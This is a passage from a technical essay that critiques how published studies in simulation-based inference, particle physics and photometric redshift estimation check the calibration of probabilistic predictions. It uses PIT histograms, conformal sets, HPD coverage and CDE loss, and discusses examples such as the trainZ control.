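The expected deviance is therefore 0.798 × 0.393 × √(1/1,000 + 1/9,000), or about 0.010, for any model. The deviance varies from one random split to another with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. Since 0.0057 is about one standard deviation below the expected value, and 0.0109 and 0.0117 are just above it, these figures can't be used to rank the models.

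The published uncertainties, which range from 0.0001 to 0.0005, make the differences look more reliable than they are because they cover only the variation between training runs. The runs almost certainly shared their calibration cases, since a new random split for each run would have made the deviances vary by about 0.0045. Reshuffling the test cases many times would bring every model's average deviance to about 0.010.

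The calculation also shows that the units in the main table are the right ones. An appendix table gives the same three figures in units of a hundredth, which would make the Gaussian model's deviance 0.000057, about 180 times smaller than chance would produce.

An HPD coverage check would have produced a very different result. At x = 9, the true z is close to −3 or 3, and the best single Gaussian is approximately N(0, 9), so the truth is always about one predicted standard deviation from the centre. HPD regions nearly always miss it if their stated probability is below 68% and nearly always contain it if it is higher. Over all values of x, the best Gaussian model's 50% regions contain the truth about 8% of the time and its 90% regions about 99%. Its deviance is about 0.2, more than 30 times the published figure. Its PIT histogram would have two spikes, near 0.16 and 0.84. This idealised model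 has a mean CRPS of 1.51, almost exactly the trained model's score, so the calculation should describe the trained model well.

Baattrup and colleagues did find the fault by other means. At 90% coverage, the Gaussian model's conformal sets spanned more than half of the range from −5 to 5, while those of the mixture model and the flow were a few times narrower and split into two pieces. The Gaussian model's sets also contained the truth too often at small x and not often enough at large x. In the idealised version, the 90% sets nearly always contain the truth when x is below about 20 and almost never do when x is above it.

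### An unexplained gap in the top-quark benchmark

The second problem in the same paper comes from particle physics. When a collision produces a top quark and its antiparticle, each can decay into particles that include a neutrino, which escapes the detector. The task is to reconstruct the two quarks from the remaining particles. Baattrup and colleagues used a public set of about 950,000 simulated collisions and concentrated on one angle whose distribution often has several peaks:

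| Model | Root mean square error | Mean CRPS | Calibration deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic solution | 1.740 | 1.036 | not applicable |
| Regression network | 1.506 | 0.943 | not applicable |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 0.0238 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 0.0886 |

The discrete flow transforms a normal distribution in a fixed number of steps, while the continuous flow does so by solving a differential equation. Their CRPS values are close, but their deviances differ almost fourfold. The paper concludes that, among flows, only those with exact densities give trustworthy uncertainties.

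Whether this follows depends on how the thresholds were set, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to its appendix, the thresholds were conformal, with 1,000 calibration events and the negative log density as the score. If so, chance alone would produce a deviance of about 0.010 for either flow. The discrete flow's 0.0238 would be about three standard deviations too high, and the continuous flow's 0.0886 would be practically impossible. The excess would point to a programming error or to calibration events that differed systematically from the evaluation events. A poor model could not explain it, because the conformal guarantee holds for any score, including a badly approximated density.

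Other statements in the appendix are also consistent with thresholds taken from each flow's own distribution. One table omits calibration because calibration depends on the absolute value of the log-likelihood. Conformal coverage doesn't, since adding a constant to every score moves the threshold by the same amount. The appendix also reports that both flows covered too little throughout the range of each quantity examined. With conformal thresholds, coverage that is too low in some places must be balanced by higher coverage than intended in others.

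If the thresholds came from the flows themselves, the gap is evidence of overconfidence. For a normal prediction of one quantity, deviances of 0.0238 and 0.0886 correspond to standard deviations about 7% and 25% too small. The flows predict several quantities jointly, so smaller errors in each could add up to the same deviance. Baattrup and colleagues suggest that the continuous flow's approximate density may be partly responsible. The approximation could matter if they compared absolute density values, but not if they used the same approximate function to rank exact draws against the truth. They also trained each type of flow only once for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the two types in general. Ranking each true value among the flow's own draws would show whether the overconfidence is real.

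### The same prediction for every galaxy

Astronomers found limits of the PIT in a much larger comparison. The expansion of the universe stretches the light of distant galaxies, and the amount of stretching, called the redshift, indicates how far away they are. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, which takes too long to record for billions of galaxies. Surveys therefore estimate most redshifts from brightness in a few colour filters, and many report a probability distribution over possible redshifts for each galaxy.

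Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches*, compared twelve redshift estimation codes for the Rubin Observatory in Chile. They simulated galaxies with known redshifts, using 44,404 for training and 399,356 for testing. One of the codes, trainZ, was a deliberately useless control. It ignored each galaxy's colours and always reported the distribution of redshifts in the training set, so it had the same fault as PRIOR-ONLY.

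trainZ did better than every real code on all the measures based on PIT values, a result that Schmidt and colleagues call alarming. It had to do well because the training and test galaxies came from the same population. Real codes made small errors of shape and location that trainZ avoided by not trying to distinguish galaxies.

The control scored worst on the conditional density estimation (CDE) loss, the average over inputs of the integral of (p(y|x) − q(y|x))². We don't know p, but expanding the square leaves only one term that doesn't involve q, and that term is the same for every predictor. The rest is the average of ∫q(y|x)² dy minus twice the average predicted density at the true answer, which we can compute from test cases. Lower values are better:

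| Code | PIT histogram | PIT values below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 | CDE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| trainZ | flat | 0.02% | −0.83 |
| FlexZBoost | among the flattest of the real codes | 2.02% | −10.60 |
| CMNN | too wide, centre too low | 0.34% | −10.43 |
| ANNz2 | among the flattest of the real codes | 2.65% | −6.88 |
| METAPhoR | too narrow | 2.29% | −6.28 |

The ideal share of extreme PIT values is 0.02%. ANNz2's training gave more weight to galaxies whose PIT values matched the desired percentiles, so its histogram is flat partly because it was trained on that measure. FlexZBoost has a similar advantage on the CDE loss, which it was designed to minimise.

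Schmidt and colleagues expect a good CDE loss to imply good results on the other measures, but CMNN had the second-best loss and a visibly wrong PIT histogram. The CDE loss is a proper score, so it combines calibration with informativeness. In the running example, it is −0.40 for the exact predictor, −0.35 for SHIFTED, −0.28 for PRIOR-ONLY and −0.21 for NARROW. NARROW therefore scores worse than PRIOR-ONLY, which ignores the data, and the loss alone doesn't show that NARROW's only fault is its width. The PIT histograms did reveal such faults in the redshift codes. Two codes with biased histograms, EAZY and LePhare, seemed to combine likelihoods incorrectly.

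Many redshift papers now report the PIT with a measure that would expose trainZ. *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026) defines both the PIT and the CDE loss. *Photometric redshifts for active galactic nuclei with LePHARE* (2026) uses the PIT and CRPS, and notes that the overall redshift distribution can produce a flat PIT histogram. *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2025) compares eight estimators using a PIT plot and errors measured at the peak of each distribution. Those errors would be large for trainZ because it gives every galaxy the same peak. *Search for quasar pairs with Gaia astrometric data. II* (2026) also measures point errors and stresses that it uses the PIT only as a diagnostic.

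Other papers use PIT values to correct the distributions, which makes a flat histogram weaker evidence. *Photometric Redshift PDFs via Neural Network Classification for DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys* (2026) applies temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant before turning them into probabilities. This made the histogram nearly uniform, and the paper concludes that the uncertainties are reliable. But trainZ has a flat histogram without any scaling, and it would also pass another of the paper's checks, which compares the sum of all the predicted distributions with the true redshifts. The paper recommends more flexible methods to users who need calibration for particular kinds of galaxies.

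Local corrections come closer to that aim. *Re-calibrating Photometric Redshift Probability Distributions Using Feature-space Regression* (2021) estimated the distribution of PIT values among similar galaxies, and correcting with it usually worked better than a single correction for all galaxies. *DEmP2026* (2026) divides galaxies into 64 cells by brightness and by the width of the predicted distribution, and flattens the PIT histogram in each. A second correction does the same within slices of estimated redshift. The first correction would improve trainZ only a little. All of trainZ's distributions have the same width, so it would end up with one distribution for each of the eight brightness bins and would still ignore colour. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration*, whose correction can depend on all the inputs, uses the CDE loss to test separately whether the correction helped, which is safer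 than checking the PIT values again.

### Published advice on choosing a check

Baattrup and colleagues recommend conformal calibration for comparing different families of models because of its finite-sample guarantee. To judge a single model's density, they recommend HPD regions or the PIT, which test the model's own probabilities. They suggest SBC or TARP when an answer has many dimensions and the relationships between them matter.

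Baattrup and colleagues' own results are evidence against the first recommendation, since all three models had deviances near the chance level. They also did not need conformal prediction to put the models on a common scale. The score they used requires a density from every model, and with a density and draws they could have run an HPD coverage check on all three. The models differed in the width of their conformal sets and in the sets' coverage at different values of x. The recommendation to report both is sound.

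The recommendation for joint predictions also needs qualifying, because WRONG CORRELATION passes SBC on each parameter and can nearly pass TARP. The sbi guide to choosing a diagnostic and the practical guide by Deistler and colleagues both recommend HPD coverage for such faults, and SBC for finding which parameter's posterior is too narrow, too wide or biased. The redshift comparison supports using rank histograms this way, since the PIT plots distinguished codes whose predictions were too wide from those whose predictions were too narrow or biased.

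sbi's advice to run as many checks as possible is sensible, but a series of passes can be less reassuring than it looks. An equivalent of trainZ would pass HPD coverage and SBC on each parameter. sbi describes TARP as able to provide a sufficient condition for a correct posterior, but trainZ would pass that too unless the reference points varied with the data.

Deistler and colleagues warn that an estimator that always returns the prior passes global coverage checks. They recommend checking before training whether the real data resemble the simulations. After training, they recommend a posterior predictive check, followed by a coverage check over many simulations and, if possible, for the observation itself. A posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting value can pass the predictive check but will fail a coverage check.

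How well a posterior predictive check exposes the opposite fault depends on the data. For a thermometer reading of 2, PRIOR-ONLY predicts new readings from N(0, 2). The actual reading lies at the 92nd percentile of that distribution and at the 79th under the exact predictor, so neither result would cause alarm. If the thermometer's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, most of PRIOR-ONLY's simulated readings would be far from the actual one.

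In an application from the same guide, Deistler and colleagues inferred 31 parameters of a simulated crab nerve circuit, using three million simulations and five neural networks. HPD coverage showed that each network was slightly overconfident but that their average was well calibrated, and SBC gave good results for the individual parameters. However, each parameter's inferred distribution was almost as wide as its prior, so SBC alone could not have distinguished this result from a failure to learn. L-C2ST, the classifier test for a single observation, was trained on 20,000 further simulations and found no fault in the result for the real recording. Simulations from the inferred parameters also closely matched the recording. With 29 of the parameters held fixed, the remaining two had a very narrow joint distribution, which shows that the data constrained combinations of parameters.

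The two guides differ on how many simulations are enough. Deistler and colleagues say reliable results usually take between 1,000 and 10,000, well above sbi's 300. But they used only 200 to check a decision-making model that needed a separate MCMC run for each simulation. With 200 simulations, observed coverage at the 90% level has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, argue that particle physicists should make conformal prediction a standard step in analyses that use machine learning. Physicists often treat a classifier's output as a probability and apply a fixed threshold to it, which assumes that the output is calibrated and that the training data match the real data. Conformal prediction instead produces prediction sets with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. Over many repetitions of an experiment, the sets contain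 the truth at least as often as stated, which is a form of guarantee physicists already use.

This is a good argument when the aim is to control an error rate. In one of their examples, three neural networks look for unusual jets, which are sprays of particles produced in collisions. The researchers used 500 ordinary jets to set each threshold so that the network would flag a chosen share of ordinary jets, such as 5%, by mistake. All three networks came close to the intended rates, which shows that the thresholds worked. How useful the networks are depends on the share of unusual jets they flag. At the 5% setting, they flagged about 75% of jets from some processes that produce electrons or muons, and a smaller share from a process that produces only gluons.

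Araz and Spannowsky say that conformal prediction does not improve a model. They therefore ask physicists to report two measures alongside overall coverage: the size of the prediction sets and the coverage at different values of important variables. Set size would reveal trainZ's weakness, and the Gaussian model would fail on both measures. In one of their demonstrations, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.7 across the inputs. If the model predicted the centre perfectly and the inputs were evenly spread, 90% intervals of constant width would cover almost every outcome where the noise is lowest but only 70% where it is highest.

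In another experiment, they took a normalizing flow trained on data from the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider and used 500 held-out events to set density thresholds. They generated 20,000 events from the flow and counted how many fell inside each region. The counts closely matched the targets, which they interpret as proof that the procedure works however inaccurate the flow is. But the conformal guarantee covers new events from the detector, not events generated by the flow, so an inaccurate flow could have failed this test. If the flow were as overconfident as NARROW, for example, 99.9% of its draws would fall inside the 90% region. The match is therefore evidence that the flow assigns similar densities to its own events and to the held-out ones. The match was worse for high-momentum muon pairs, where too few generated events fell inside the 90% region, although that sample was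 small.
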